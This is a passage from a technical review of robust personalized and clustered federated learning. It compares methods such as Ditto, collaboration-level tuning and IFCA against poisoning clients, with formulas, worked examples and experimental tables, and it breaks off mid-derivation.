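The simplest alternative to Ditto is fine-tuning, in which each client continues training the finished shared model on its own data, with no penalty for moving away from the shared model. On CelebA with 50% label poisoning, both methods reached 72.1% accuracy. Per-FedAvg, which trains the shared model to be a good starting point for a few local steps, reached 75.6%. On FEMNIST under the same attack, Ditto did best at 76.7%, followed by fine-tuning at 73.4% and Per-FedAvg at 60.4%.

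Other ways of holding a private model near the shared one gave similar results. One variant penalises changes more heavily in the parameters that matter most to the shared model's predictions. Another penalises differences between the two models' predictions. On FEMNIST, these variants reached 75.6% and 75.2%, within two points of Ditto. L2SGD reached 73.2% on FEMNIST and 72.5% on CelebA. These results support personalization in general more than Ditto's squared penalty in particular.

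Training the private models alongside the shared one can still work better than fine-tuning afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared model under attack may improve at first and become corrupted only later, so a private model trained throughout can learn from it while it is still useful. In the more uneven version of FEMNIST, with 20% model replacement, Ditto with its best fixed λ_D reached 88.8% and fine-tuning 75.1%, but local training reached 90.3%.

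A recent result from a setting without attackers is less favourable. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) examined federated fine-tuning of pretrained language models in which a client might have only twenty examples. It measured the benefit to the worst-off client, where higher is better:

| Dataset | Local training | Ditto |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | −0.584 | −0.520 |
| Sentiment140 | −0.476 | −0.490 |
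| PubMed | −0.221 | −0.203 |

Ditto performed about as well as local training on all three, and the methods that kept every client on the shared model did much better. Increasing λ_D over a hundredfold range helped only somewhat. The paper's explanation is that a private model fitted to twenty examples is poor, and pulling it towards a good model does not fix it.

This fits the formula for λ_D*, which gives a large value when m is small. For clients with little data, the best version of Ditto is close to the shared model, and the private model adds little except storage and computing. But a strong pull toward the shared model also passes on nearly all of an attacker's influence. Ditto therefore gives the least protection to the clients with the least data, even though they have the most to gain from learning with others.

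### A robust rule inside Ditto

Since the private models can be no safer than λ_D and w allow, Li and colleagues also combined Ditto with clipping, which shortens any update longer than that round's median length. On FEMNIST, with the best fixed λ_D in each test, the accuracies were:

| Attack | Clipping alone | Ditto alone | Ditto with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% model replacement | 79.5% | 69.1% | 81.3% |
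| 20% model replacement | 6.1% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| 80% label poisoning | 40.8% | 67.2% | 64.5% |

With 10% model replacement, clipping accounted for most of the improvement, and personalization added about two points. With 20%, the clipped shared model had collapsed by the end of training, but the private models still did better than local training, which reached 62.0%, probably because they had benefited from rounds before the collapse. Under label poisoning, Ditto with clipping was slightly worse than Ditto alone. Clipping limits the length of an update, and most of the clients were sending updates of ordinary length that pointed in the wrong direction.

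On CelebA, the experiments combined Ditto with Multi-Krum instead. When 80% of the clients sent random updates, Multi-Krum alone reached 61.7% accuracy, Ditto alone 70.8% and the two together 88.5%. When 20% of the clients used model replacement, the combination reached only 71.3%, compared with 87.0% for the median without Ditto. The experiments did not combine Ditto with the median on this task, although the median alone had preserved most of the shared model's accuracy. The server can choose which robust rule to use with Ditto, but a poor choice can lose more accuracy than personalization recovers.

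### A pull with a limit

A different penalty can bound the damage even if attackers control the shared model w completely. Ditto's penalty is squared, so its pull on a client's model v, λ_D(w − v), grows in proportion to the distance between the two models. With the unsquared penalty r‖v − w‖, the pull would have the same strength r at any distance.

Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, work out the consequences for the same kind of estimation problem. The client's estimate becomes

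v̂_k = x̄_k + min{r, |w − x̄_k|} · sign(w − x̄_k).

A client whose own mean lies within r of w adopts w. Any other client moves from its own mean towards w by exactly r. The client's estimate therefore stays within r of its own mean, whatever the others report. In the earlier example, with r = 2, the client would move by no more than 2 even if attackers moved w to a million.

Their method also makes w itself robust. It chooses w and all the private estimates together, which makes w a Huber estimate of the clients' means: close reports influence it as they would an ordinary average, but the influence of a distant one stops growing. Suppose the honest clients' true values all lie within δ of some common point, and measure everything in units of σ. Then, for any t ≥ 2 and a suitable r, every honest client's error is below

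C·(√(t/(Nm)) + min{δ, q} + (f/N)·q), with q = √((log N + t)/m),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), where C is a constant. The first term is roughly the error from pooling everyone's data when all the true values are equal. The second is the price of honest differences, and it stops growing once δ reaches q, which is about the worst error among N clients who train alone. The attackers' contribution is in the third term, and it shrinks as clients collect more data. The error floor for a single shared model does not.

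The guarantee holds whatever the attackers report, and r need not depend on δ or on the number of attackers. But the theorem's constants are large. For 100 clients with 25 readings each and t = 2, its value of r is about 44, while a client working alone is typically off by 2. An r that large would offer little protection by itself. Duan and Wang treat the constant in front of σ/√m as tunable, and a constant of 1 gives r = 2 in this example.

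An unsquared penalty had been proposed before Ditto. *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) gave every client its own copy of the model and penalised the sum of the absolute differences between the copy's parameters and the server's. For each parameter, the server moves its value a fixed step towards each client's value, however far away that value is. An attacker who reports a million therefore has no more influence than one who reports a value just above the server's, though a larger number of attackers still has more influence. However, RSA aimed to produce a single model that suited the honest clients as a group, and its clients sent their own copies to the server, whereas Ditto's clients keep theirs.

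### Later variants

Several later methods build on Ditto's idea of keeping a private model near a shared one. *On ADMM in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) describes Lp-Proj, which compares the two models only after projecting the private one into a small random subspace that all clients share. Differences outside that subspace are therefore not penalized. *FedTilt* (2025) builds on Ditto's combination of a shared and a private objective, and also aims for both fairness and robustness. *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) introduces DP-Ditto, a version with formal privacy protection, and works out how many rounds of shared training to run for a given privacy budget.

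*One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Lan, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) addresses the unbounded shift with a method called PRoBit+. It uses the same squared penalty as Ditto but restricts what clients can send. For each parameter, a client reports only +1 or −1, chosen at random so that the report, multiplied by a fixed size B, is correct on average. The server averages these reports and multiplies by B. An attacker can always send the wrong sign but cannot send a larger number, so f attackers among N clients can shift the expected change in a parameter by at most 2B·f/N per round.

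In the attack tests, B was 0.01, so attackers making up 10% of clients could shift a parameter by at most 0.002 in one round. Over the 300 rounds of training, the total shift could reach 0.6 if the attackers always pushed in the same direction and nothing corrected it. Honest updates would correct some of this, but the limit for a single round does not show how much.

The experiments compared PRoBit+ with several other ways of merging updates. The table gives accuracy when 10% of clients were attackers, who sent large random values, flipped and enlarged their updates, colluded to make the combined update zero, or copied an honest client.

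| Task | Attack | Plain averaging | Geometric median | PRoBit+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Random values | 10.0% | 85.3% | 78.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sign flipping | 49.4% | 85.1% | 66.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Zero sum | 10.4% | 76.1% | 42.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Copying | 85.3% | 79.9% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random values | 14.5% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sign flipping | 37.8% | 64.2% | 51.1% |
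| CIFAR-10 | Zero sum | 0.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Copying | 64.0% | 63.9% | 56.7% |

The geometric median, which receives full-precision updates, outperformed PRoBit+ in every comparison. PRoBit+ beat the other one-bit methods, including a version of RSA, in all four CIFAR-10 tests, and it sends about one thirty-second as much data as a method that sends 32-bit numbers. It is therefore a reasonable choice where bandwidth is limited, but these results give no reason to prefer it for robustness alone.

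These results also give little evidence about whether a client should join. Clients keep private models during training, but the algorithm returns the shared model at the end. Lan and colleagues did not include local training in the comparison. Each Fashion-MNIST client in their tests had at most two of the ten classes, and a model that only has to tell two kinds of clothing apart could do very well on its client's data without help from other clients.

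## How much collaboration is best when some clients are attackers

Li and colleagues' formula for the best pull strength assumes that the attackers' errors partly cancel and that the server takes a plain average. Allouah and colleagues drop both assumptions in their 2024 work on fine-tuning personalization. They let attackers send any message and use a robust rule to limit the effect of those messages. They then work out how far each honest client should move from local training towards the shared model.

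### The objective and the algorithm

Honest client i chooses its model θ to minimise

(1 − λ)·L_i(θ) + λ·L_H(θ),

where L_i is the loss on the client's own data, L_H is the average loss over the honest clients, and λ is the *collaboration level*. At λ = 0 the client trains alone, and at λ = 1 it wants the same shared model as everyone else.

The client cannot compute L_H because it does not know who is honest. It can only estimate the gradient of L_H with a robust rule F, such as the trimmed mean. In each round:

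1. Client i sends its current model θ_i to all the other clients.
2. Each of them replies with the gradient of its own loss at θ_i. Attackers reply with anything they like.
3. Client i computes its own gradient g_i and applies F to all N gradients, which gives R_i.
4. It replaces θ_i with θ_i − η((1 − λ)g_i + λR_i), where η is the learning rate. If the result falls outside the permitted set of parameters, the client moves it to the nearest point inside.

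Attackers can influence only R_i, and λ scales down whatever error they cause there. Nobody can tamper with g_i.

The procedure takes a lot of computation because every client acts as the server of its own training process. With 20 clients, they compute 20 × 19 = 380 gradients for one another in each round, compared with 20 gradients in ordinary federated training. With 600 clients, the number rises to 359,400. Allouah and colleagues say that the algorithm is inefficient and that they use it to study what collaboration can achieve in principle. The procedure also exposes more than Ditto, where each client keeps its private model to itself. Here, every attacker receives each honest client's model in every round and can tailor its replies to that model.

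### The best level for estimating a mean

The effect of λ is easiest to see in mean estimation, the kind of problem behind Ditto's formula. Client i has a true value μ_i and m readings with noise variance σ² and mean x̄_i. Its estimate is

(1 − λ)·x̄_i + λ·F(x̄₁, …, x̄_N).

The error of this estimate has three parts. The first is sampling noise in the client's own mean and in the honest average. Its expected square is σ²/m − A(2λ − λ²), where A = (1 − 1/(N − f))·σ²/m, so it shrinks as λ grows. The second is mismatch, since mixing in the honest average adds λ²d² if μ_i lies a distance d from the average of the honest clients' true values. The third comes from the attackers, who can push F away from the average of the honest reports. The expected variance of the honest reports is A + σ_h², where σ_h² is the honest spread, so a rule with robustness coefficient κ limits this part to λ²κ(A + σ_h²).

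Together the three parts come to

σ²/m − 2Aλ + λ²·((1 + κ)A + d² + κσ_h²).

The bound that Allouah and colleagues prove is three times this expression, because the square of a sum of three terms can be up to three times the sum of their squares. The factor does not affect which λ is best. Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ* = A / ((1 + κ)A + d² + κσ_h²).

As in Ditto's formula, clients should collaborate more when their data are noisy and less when honest clients differ widely. A client that is far from the others should also collaborate less. κ represents the effect of attackers and multiplies both the noise and the spread among honest clients. Even if all honest clients have the same true value, λ* is 1/(1 + κ), so full collaboration is best only when κ is zero.

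In this model, λ* is above zero for any finite d and σ_h. When λ is small, the benefit of collaborating grows in proportion to λ while the harm grows with λ², so a little collaboration is always better than none.

### A worked example

Allouah and colleagues simulated 600 clients with 20 readings each, a noise standard deviation of 15 and an honest standard deviation σ_h of 2. A client's own mean then has an expected squared error of 225/20 = 11.25. They set κ to its smallest possible value, f/(N − 2f), and d² to roughly σ_h², which is right for a typical client.

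The table gives λ* and the expected squared errors from the sum above, without the factor 3. Leaving out the factor gives a close approximation for the average over hundreds of honest clients, because an attack that moves the estimate away from some clients' true values moves it towards others'. The values are for attackers who shift the rule's output as far as κ allows.

| Attackers | σ_h | κ | λ* | Error, local training | Error, λ = 1 | Error, λ = λ* |
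|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 11.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 11.3 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| 150 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 7.5 |

With 150 attackers, a quarter of all clients, the shared estimate is slightly worse than working alone, but a client that goes about halfway between the two cuts its error in half. In simulations, the best collaboration level, λ, also reduced the error by 50% compared with local training. The best λ followed the same trends as the formula when the researchers varied the spread among honest clients, the number of attackers and the noise.

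The noise σ strongly affects λ*. With 100 attackers and σ_h = 2, λ* rises from 0.01 to 0.74 as σ increases from 1 to 31, the range in the simulations.

The best level of collaboration also differs from client to client. With 100 attackers, a client at the honest average has a λ* of 0.75, while one three honest standard deviations away has a λ* of 0.22. One setting for the whole federation would therefore serve unusual clients badly. A client does not know its own d, and estimating λ* is a separate problem.

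This example favours collaboration because κ is low and the attackers made little effort to resemble honest clients. For the trimmed mean with 5 attackers among 100 clients, the proven value of κ is about six times the theoretical minimum. Making κ six times larger in the second row of the table would lower λ* from 0.59 to 0.30. The attackers flipped the signs of their reports, and since the honest values centred on 10, the false reports centred on about −10, roughly five standard deviations away.

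The theorem also guarantees any one client less than the table shows, because the attackers might push that client in the wrong direction. With 100 attackers, the proven bound on the client's error at λ* is three times 4.6, or about 13.9, which is more than the 11.25 the client could expect alone. A tighter calculation, which adds the root-mean-square sizes of the errors instead of tripling their squares, limits the error to 8.8 for a client with d = σ_h. Such a client gains from joining even in the worst case, provided the rule achieves κ = 0.25.

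### Where this disagrees with Ditto's formula

Ditto's private estimate puts a weight of λ_D/(1 + λ_D) on the shared average, and this weight plays the same role as λ. Without attackers, the two theories agree. The best pull strength, λ_D, is σ²/(m·σ_h²) = 2.81, which gives a weight of 0.74.

If 100 of the 600 clients are independent attackers of the kind Li and colleagues assume, with a standard deviation of 10, the best pull strength falls only to 2.79 and the weight stays at 0.74. Under Allouah and colleagues' assumptions, the same number of attackers lowers the best weight to 0.59. Ditto's formula would give 0.59 only if the attackers' standard deviation were about 117.

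The difference comes entirely from what an attacker is allowed to do. The hundred independent errors add less than 0.03 to the variance of the average, and would add even less in a larger federation with the same share of attackers. The damage from coordinated attackers depends, through κ, on their share of the clients, so a larger federation gives no extra protection. Allouah and colleagues make the same criticism of Ditto, noting that its theory covers only linear regression and random Gaussian attacks.

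Independent errors reasonably describe faulty sensors or careless labelling. If a client prepares for a coordinated attack but meets only faults, its error rises only slightly. With no attackers, a weight of 0.59 gives an error of 3.3, compared with 3.0 at the best weight. Preparing only for faults and meeting a coordinated attack also adds little error if the server uses a robust rule. With 100 coordinated attackers, a weight of 0.74 gives 5.0 instead of 4.6. Since plain averaging would leave the damage unbounded at either weight, choosing a robust rule matters far more here than choosing between 0.59 and 0.74.

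### The bound for classification

For binary classification, Allouah and colleagues bound a client's excess local risk, meaning how much worse its trained model does on fresh local data than the best model available to it. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

(1 − μ/2L)^T · (L/μ) · C₀ + 5λ²·LκG²/μ² + 2λΦ + 4β·√((1 − λ + λ/(N − f))²/m + λ²/(m(N − f))).

L and μ are upper and lower limits on how sharply the losses curve, and C₀ measures how far the starting model is from the best value of the client's training objective.

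The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second is the optimization error that attackers cause, which equals the shared model's error floor multiplied by λ². For a client that collaborates at half strength (λ = 1/2), this error is a quarter of that floor.

The third term is the error from training on a partly wrong objective. Φ bounds the difference between any model's risk on the client's own data and its average risk over all honest clients. The term contains Φ twice because the mismatch can make the trained model look better than it is and also make the client's ideal model look worse than it is.

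The last term is the sampling error. β grows roughly with the square root of P, the pseudo-dimension, which measures the variety of patterns the chosen type of model can fit. At λ = 0 the term is 4β/√m, because the client learns only from its own m samples. At λ = 1 it is about 4β/√(m(N − f)), because the client learns from the samples of all N − f honest clients. With 100 honest clients, this makes the sampling error ten times smaller, and that reduction is the only benefit of collaboration in the bound.

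To find the best λ, Allouah and colleagues simplify the square root, assume many clients and many rounds, replace κ with f/N, and drop constants and logarithms. The result is

λ* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/N)·G²),

cut off at 0 and 1. The numerator compares what the client could gain from more data with what it would lose through mismatch. The denominator is the damage that attackers can do.

Without attackers, the denominator of this formula is zero, so the client should collaborate fully if the numerator is positive and not at all if it is negative. In mean estimation, by contrast, the best level without attackers was an intermediate 0.74. The classification bound gives no intermediate level without attackers because its mismatch term is proportional to λ, as if the client's own data always differed from the others' in the most harmful way. Attackers add a term proportional to λ², which produces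 intermediate levels.

### When local training wins

The simplified formula gives λ* = 0 when Φ exceeds √(P/m), or equivalently when m exceeds P/Φ². Suppose that phone users who want "tea" and those who want "coffee" are equally common. A model that always suggests "tea" has an error rate of 0 for the tea users, 1 for the coffee users and ½ on average, so Φ is ½. Training alone is then best for users with more than 4P examples. If the users were more alike and Φ were ¼, they would need more than 16P examples for training alone to be best.

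This threshold does not depend on the number of attackers, because the harm they do is proportional to λ², which is negligible compared with the other two effects when λ is close to zero. In this formula, attackers lower the best level of collaboration, but only mismatch can reduce it to zero.

The simplified formula leaves out large constants. For P = 100 and Φ = ½, its threshold is 400 examples, but with the constants restored and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 10,000. Below roughly that number, the bound for local training also exceeds 1, so it is uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed 1. The formula shows which way λ* moves, but a client can't rely on it to choose a setting.

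Attackers matter much more when a client has to choose between local training and the shared estimate, with nothing in between. In the mean-estimation example with σ_h = 2, local training beats the shared estimate once about 146 of the 600 clients are attackers. If each client has 40 readings instead of 20, about 75 attackers are enough. With 57 or more readings, local training is better even without attackers.

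Allouah and colleagues found the same pattern on real data, in a task where 20 clients learned to tell phishing websites from legitimate ones. As each client received more examples, local training began to beat the shared robust model at a smaller share of attackers. Clients with more data have less to gain from the others, and collecting more data does not remove the part of the attack error that comes from differences between honest clients.

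### Experiments with classifiers

The main classification experiments also used 20 clients. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the phishing data and a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They used a Dirichlet distribution to give clients different mixtures of classes, and tested each client on data with its own mixture. The attackers flipped the signs of their gradients. The defence was nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, a combination they regarded as the best available for uneven data. The reported curves are averages over five runs.

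An intermediate λ gave the best accuracy on MNIST with 3 or 6 attackers and little data per client, and on the phishing data with 3 attackers. Full collaboration fell behind when there were many attackers, when clients' class mixtures differed strongly, or when each client had plenty of data.

With 9 attackers and full collaboration, accuracy on clients' own test data fell below 50%, which is no better than guessing on a two-class task such as phishing. Reducing λ recovered much of the loss. The theory gives a reason for the sharp decline. The smallest κ any robust rule can achieve is 0.21 with 3 attackers among 20 clients, 0.75 with 6 and 4.5 with 9. Even if all honest clients had the same true value, the formula for means would therefore limit λ* to 0.82, 0.57 and 0.18 respectively.

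These results support the general argument, but the theorem does not cover them. Its bound requires strongly convex losses and two classes, whereas a convolutional network's loss is not convex and MNIST has ten classes. Allouah and colleagues partly addressed these mismatches by training a logistic regression to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One of these tests had 200 clients with 32 images each.

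A more serious limitation is that the main text reports only one attack, sign flipping. An appendix adds Auto-FOE, which tunes the strength of a reversed update to do as much damage as possible, but tests it only on the phishing task. Neither attack exploits the attackers' ability to see each client's model. The comparison also picks the best λ after seeing how well each value performed, so the experiments show how much a well-chosen level of collaboration could help, but not whether a client could have chosen it in advance.

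### Whose data the model is for

Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study clients that exchange models directly with their neighbours, without a server. Under attack, they recommend cooperation when honest clients' data differ greatly and each client has few samples, but consider it unnecessary when honest clients all have the same kind of data.

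The two papers measure success on different data. Ye and colleagues want each client's model to work on the combined data of all honest clients. The model of a hospital that trains alone does badly on other hospitals' patients, and increasingly so as the hospitals differ more, so the mismatch Φ in their bound is a penalty for training alone. Allouah and colleagues want the model to work on the client's own data, which makes the same Φ a penalty for collaborating. Their analysis suits a hospital that treats only its own patients, while Ye and colleagues' analysis suits one that plans to publish its model for others.

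They largely agree about attackers. In Ye and colleagues' bound for cooperation, the attack adds an error that depends on the robust rule, the noise in the gradients and the differences between honest clients. More samples per client do not reduce this error. Ye and colleagues therefore see little point in cooperation among clients with identical data, because a client with enough samples can learn the task alone, while one that cooperates still has the attack error. This argument assumes plenty of samples. In the mean-estimation formula, clients with identical true values and few readings should still collaborate, at a level of 1/(1 + κ).

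Both papers compare upper bounds on the error, but a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. A lower bound is stronger evidence because no method can beat it. *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi, 2025) proves one for clients in groups whose members all have the same true value. Each client has one reading with variance 1, so a client working alone has an expected squared error of 1. If there are r attackers for every honest client, and r is less than about 2.5, no method can bring the average honest client's error below about 0.2r.

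With very many clients, their own method has an error of roughly r times that of local training, so collaboration helps the average client as long as attackers are fewer than about half of all clients. Allouah and colleagues' formula gives the same figure. With identical true values and the smallest possible κ, the approximation used in the table gives an error at λ* of r = f/(N − f) times that of local training. With 10% attackers, both give an error of about 0.11, compared with 1 for local training and a lower bound of 0.02.

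Managoli and colleagues also let each client decide how much weight to give the server's estimate, based on what the server observes. The server discards isolated reports, groups the rest into clusters and sends out the median of each cluster with an estimate of its quality. It estimates quality by comparing the number of reports in a cluster with the number that honest clients should have produced, since an excess suggests attackers. If the server's squared error could be as large as g², the client gives the server's estimate a weight of 1/(1 + g²) and gives the remaining weight to its own reading. A clean cluster gets a weight near 1. If no cluster lies near the client's own reading, the client uses only that reading.

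This is the collaboration level again, with an estimate of the contamination in place of a known κ. However, it depends on the strong assumption that the groups' true values lie at least 13.5 standard deviations apart, so that no false report can affect two groups at once. The guarantee also covers only the average client. Attackers do best by concentrating on a few groups, whose members then rely almost entirely on their own readings, while everyone else gets nearly the full benefit of collaboration.

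*Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) uses clients' gradients to decide during training which clients should collaborate, rather than putting them in fixed groups. It proves that training converges for several kinds of loss. The paper lists robustness to adversarial clients as one of the method's wider benefits, separately from its proven results. Its theory assumes that clients' true gradients are known, but in practice each client can only estimate its gradient from samples. An attacker can also report a gradient chosen to make it look like a useful collaborator.

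## Training a separate model for each group of similar clients

Clustered federated learning sorts clients into K groups by similarity and trains one model per group. Each client shares fully with the others in its group and not at all with the rest, whereas a collaboration level sets how much a client takes from all the others together.

In the ten-client example, seven clients reported 0 and three reported 10, and the server had no way to determine whether the tens were false. A server that keeps one value per group can return 0 to the clients that reported 0 and 10 to those that reported 10 without determining this. Honest clients that reported 10 then get the right answer, and if the tens came from attackers, no honest client uses the false value. An attacker would do better to report 2, which is close enough to 0 for the server to place the attacker in the group that reported 0.

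The same reasoning applies to the error floor of a shared model, 4κG². G² is small within a group of similar clients, so the floor is low as long as the server finds the right groups and attackers do not make up too much of any group.

### How to form the groups

*A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (Ben Ali, El-Rifai and colleagues, 2025) classifies the methods by the information they use to group clients. Some use the updates clients send, some use the losses clients measure on their own data, and some require extra encrypted information about clients' data. Theoretical papers tend to use the first two, which reveal less, while applied papers mostly use the third because it is efficient.

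Sattler, Müller and Samek (2020) group clients by the direction of their gradients. The server first trains one shared model until it stops improving. The average gradient is then zero, but individual gradients can still be nonzero. The two phone users who finish the same phrase with "tea" and "coffee" have gradients of −½ and +½. The server splits the clients into two groups whose gradients point in different directions, trains a model for each, and repeats the procedure inside each group.

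Ghosh, Chung and colleagues (2020) let clients choose their own group in the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA). In each round, the server sends K models to every client. Each client picks the model with the lowest loss on its own data and returns its choice with its gradient for that model. The server then updates each model with the average gradient of the clients that chose it.

Neither method has any defence against false updates. A slightly older one does. Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, proposed three stages:

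1. Each client trains a model alone and sends it to the server.
2. The server sorts these local models into K groups.
3. Within each group, the server trains a new model with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

If clients have plenty of data, local models from the same group lie so close together that a simple distance threshold separates the groups. With less data, the server uses a trimmed form of K-means, a standard clustering method. It assigns each local model to the nearest of K centres and finds the geometric median of the models at each centre. It then averages only the models within a fixed distance of that median, so a few extreme models cannot move the centre far. The server uses this average as the new centre and repeats the process.

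For strongly convex losses, the distance between the trained model of group k and the best possible one is at most of order

(f/(n_k + f))·d/√m + d/√(m·n_k),

where n_k is the number of honest clients in the group and d the number of parameters. The first term is the attackers' contribution, with all f of them counted against every group. It shrinks as clients collect more data, which the floor for a shared model does not do. This is because Ghosh and colleagues assume that all honest clients in a group draw their data from the same source, so that with enough data they agree. Compared with methods that have no robust step, theirs reduced the error by at least 53% on simulated data and 33% on real data in typical settings.

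### Wrong groups without any attackers

A server that sorts clients into the wrong groups can leave them worse off than if they had trained alone, even when every client is honest. Werner, He and colleagues (2023) constructed small examples of this for several methods in *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*.

IFCA can get stuck with dissimilar clients in the same group. For example, suppose two clients have losses (x + 0.5)² and (x − 0.5)², which are minimized at −0.5 and 0.5, and the two group models start at −1.5 and 0. The first client has a loss of 1 under the first model and 0.25 under the second, while the second client has losses of 4 and 0.25. Both clients therefore choose the second model. Their gradients there are +1 and −1, which average to zero, so that model does not move. The first model does not move either, because neither client chose it. Both clients keep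 a loss of 0.25 permanently, though each could have reached zero by training alone.

The failure can also occur when the second model starts away from 0. If the first model is at −1.5, both clients choose the second whenever it starts between −1.5 and 0.5. Small gradient steps then move it to 0, where it stays. Letting each client take several steps before the server averages their results does not help, because those results lie symmetrically around 0.

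Splitting by gradient direction has a different weakness, which is that the server never reconsiders a split. Suppose three clients have the gradients x, x − ½ and x − ½, so the second and third belong together. The third client's gradient is noisy, however. Half the time it comes out as x, and half the time as x − 1. The average of the true gradients is zero at x = ⅓, where the first client's gradient is ⅓ and the second's is −⅙. With probability one half, the third client also reports ⅓, and the server groups it with the first. From then on the two halves train separately, and more data cannot correct the mistake. (Werner and colleagues place the shared optimum at ¼ and describe a different wrong split, but the gradients they give average to zero at ⅓.)

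A third example concerns the most obvious method, in which each client sends the gradient at its own current model and the server groups clients with similar gradients. Three clients start at x = 1.5 with gradients 1, 1 and −1, and the learning rate is ½. The server correctly groups the first two, whose best value is x = 0. After one step, these two are at x = 1 and the third is at its own best value, x = 2. The second client's loss has a flat spot at x = 1, so its gradient there is zero, like the third client's at x = 2. The server now groups the second and third clients, and the second stays at x = 1 because both gradients are zero.

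The two gradients are both zero only because the clients computed them at different models. At x = 1, the third client's gradient would have been −2. This method also fails when training succeeds, because every client's gradient goes to zero as its model approaches its optimum, and the gradients then no longer distinguish the groups.

### Comparing gradients at the same model

Werner and colleagues avoid these failures by having all clients compute gradients at the same model and by forming the groups afresh in every round. In each round of their method, Federated-Clustering:

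1. Client i sends its current model θ_i to all the other clients.
2. Each of them replies with the gradient of its own loss at θ_i.
3. Client i takes its own gradient as the first estimate v of its group's gradient.
4. It keeps every gradient that lies within a radius τ of v, replaces all the others with v itself, and averages all N of them to get a new v. It repeats this step several times.
5. It moves its model to θ_i − ηv.

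Nobody has to know K, because each client looks only for its own neighbours. In the flat-spot example, the second client, at x = 1, would receive the first client's gradient at that point, ⅔, and the third's, −2. With a suitable radius, it keeps the first client's gradient and ignores the third's, so it moves on towards 0, whereas local training would have left it at the flat spot.

Because of the replacement in step 4, each pass moves the estimate only part of the way to the true group average. Suppose a client's group has five members with gradients 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which average 0, and five clients from another group all report 10. The client's own gradient is 2, and its radius is 5. The five tens lie outside the radius, so the client replaces each of them with 2, and the average of the ten numbers is 1. The next two passes give 0.5 and 0.25. Each pass halves the error because half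 of the clients belong to the group.

Suppose an attacker replaces one of the tens. If it reports a million, the client ignores it. A report of 7 falls just within the radius on the first pass and pulls the estimate to 1.5 instead of 1, but it is then too far away to count, and the estimate goes to 0 as before. The attacker's best choice is 6, which stays within the radius on every pass, so the estimate settles at 1.

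In general, f attackers at the edge of the radius τ move the estimate by f·τ/n_i, where n_i is the number of honest clients in the group, provided all the honest clients lie within the radius. A larger radius lets attackers move the estimate further, but a smaller one leaves honest members of the group outside it.

### The error of the estimate

Werner and colleagues set the radius τ to about √(δσΔ), where σ² is the variance of a single client's gradient around its true value, Δ is the smallest distance between the true gradients of two groups, and δ = n_i/N is the group's share of all clients. When the groups are far enough apart, this radius lies between the noise and the separation Δ.

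They first analyse grouping on its own, for groups whose members all have the same true gradient. They require Δ to be large compared with σ/δ, and the attackers' share β = f/N to be small compared with δ. After enough passes, the expected squared error of v is then at most of order

σ²/n_i + σ³/Δ + βσΔ.

The first term is the error of a plain average over the group, which would remain even if the group's members were known. The second is the extra error from not knowing them. Some honest members send outlying gradients that fall outside the radius, and some gradients from other groups fall inside it by chance. Both happen less often when the groups are far apart.

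The third term comes from attackers at the edge of the radius. They cause a shift of f·τ/n_i, whose square is (β²/δ)·σΔ. This is at most βσΔ when β is no larger than δ. The error grows with the separation because the radius does.

With σ = 1, Δ = 10, n_i = 25 and β = 0.05, and leaving out the unknown constants, the three terms are 0.04, 0.1 and 0.5. They sum to 0.64, compared with 1 for the client's own gradient. Most of this error comes from the attackers, who make up 5% of the clients. If Δ is 20, the terms become 0.04, 0.05 and 1, and the client would have a slightly better estimate if it used only its own gradient.

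The choice of radius explains why an attack does more damage when the groups are easier to tell apart. In the proof, the error from cutting off honest members is of order σ⁴/τ², so a wide radius is best when there are no attackers. A client that expects attackers could choose a narrower radius, which would increase this error a little but limit the attackers' influence. This precaution may sacrifice little accuracy, since narrower radii did not reduce it much in a test on CIFAR-10 without attackers.

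Werner and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a squared error below the order of σ⁴/Δ² + σ²/n_i, even without attackers. In the example this is 0.01 + 0.04 before constants, so their method is fairly close to the limit when all clients are honest. They give no such limit for the error term due to attackers.

A shared model would do much worse in this example. If two equally large groups have true gradients 10 apart, each gradient is 5 from the average, so G² is 25. With 5% attackers, the floor (f/N)G² is 1.25. This floor grows with the square of the separation, whereas βσΔ grows only linearly. Even if a defence removed all of the attackers' influence, the average would still be 5 away from the gradient that either group needs.

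### Why the training error can still fall to zero

For training, clients in the same group no longer need identical gradients. Werner and colleagues assume instead that

‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L̄_i(θ)‖² ≤ A²‖∇L̄_i(θ)‖² for every θ,

where L̄_i is the average loss of client i's group. This is nearly the condition with which Karimireddy and colleagues escaped the floor for a shared model, but it now has to hold only inside each group. The members of a group therefore share their optima. The phone users who want "tea" can meet this condition among themselves, even though they could never meet it together with those who want "coffee".

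The separation condition is ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_j(θ)‖² ≥ Δ² − D²‖∇L_i(θ)‖² for clients i and j in different groups. At client i's optimum, the gradient of a client from another group must therefore have norm at least Δ. Elsewhere the two gradients may be closer, by an amount that depends on D.

After T rounds, the average squared length of client i's true gradient is then at most of order

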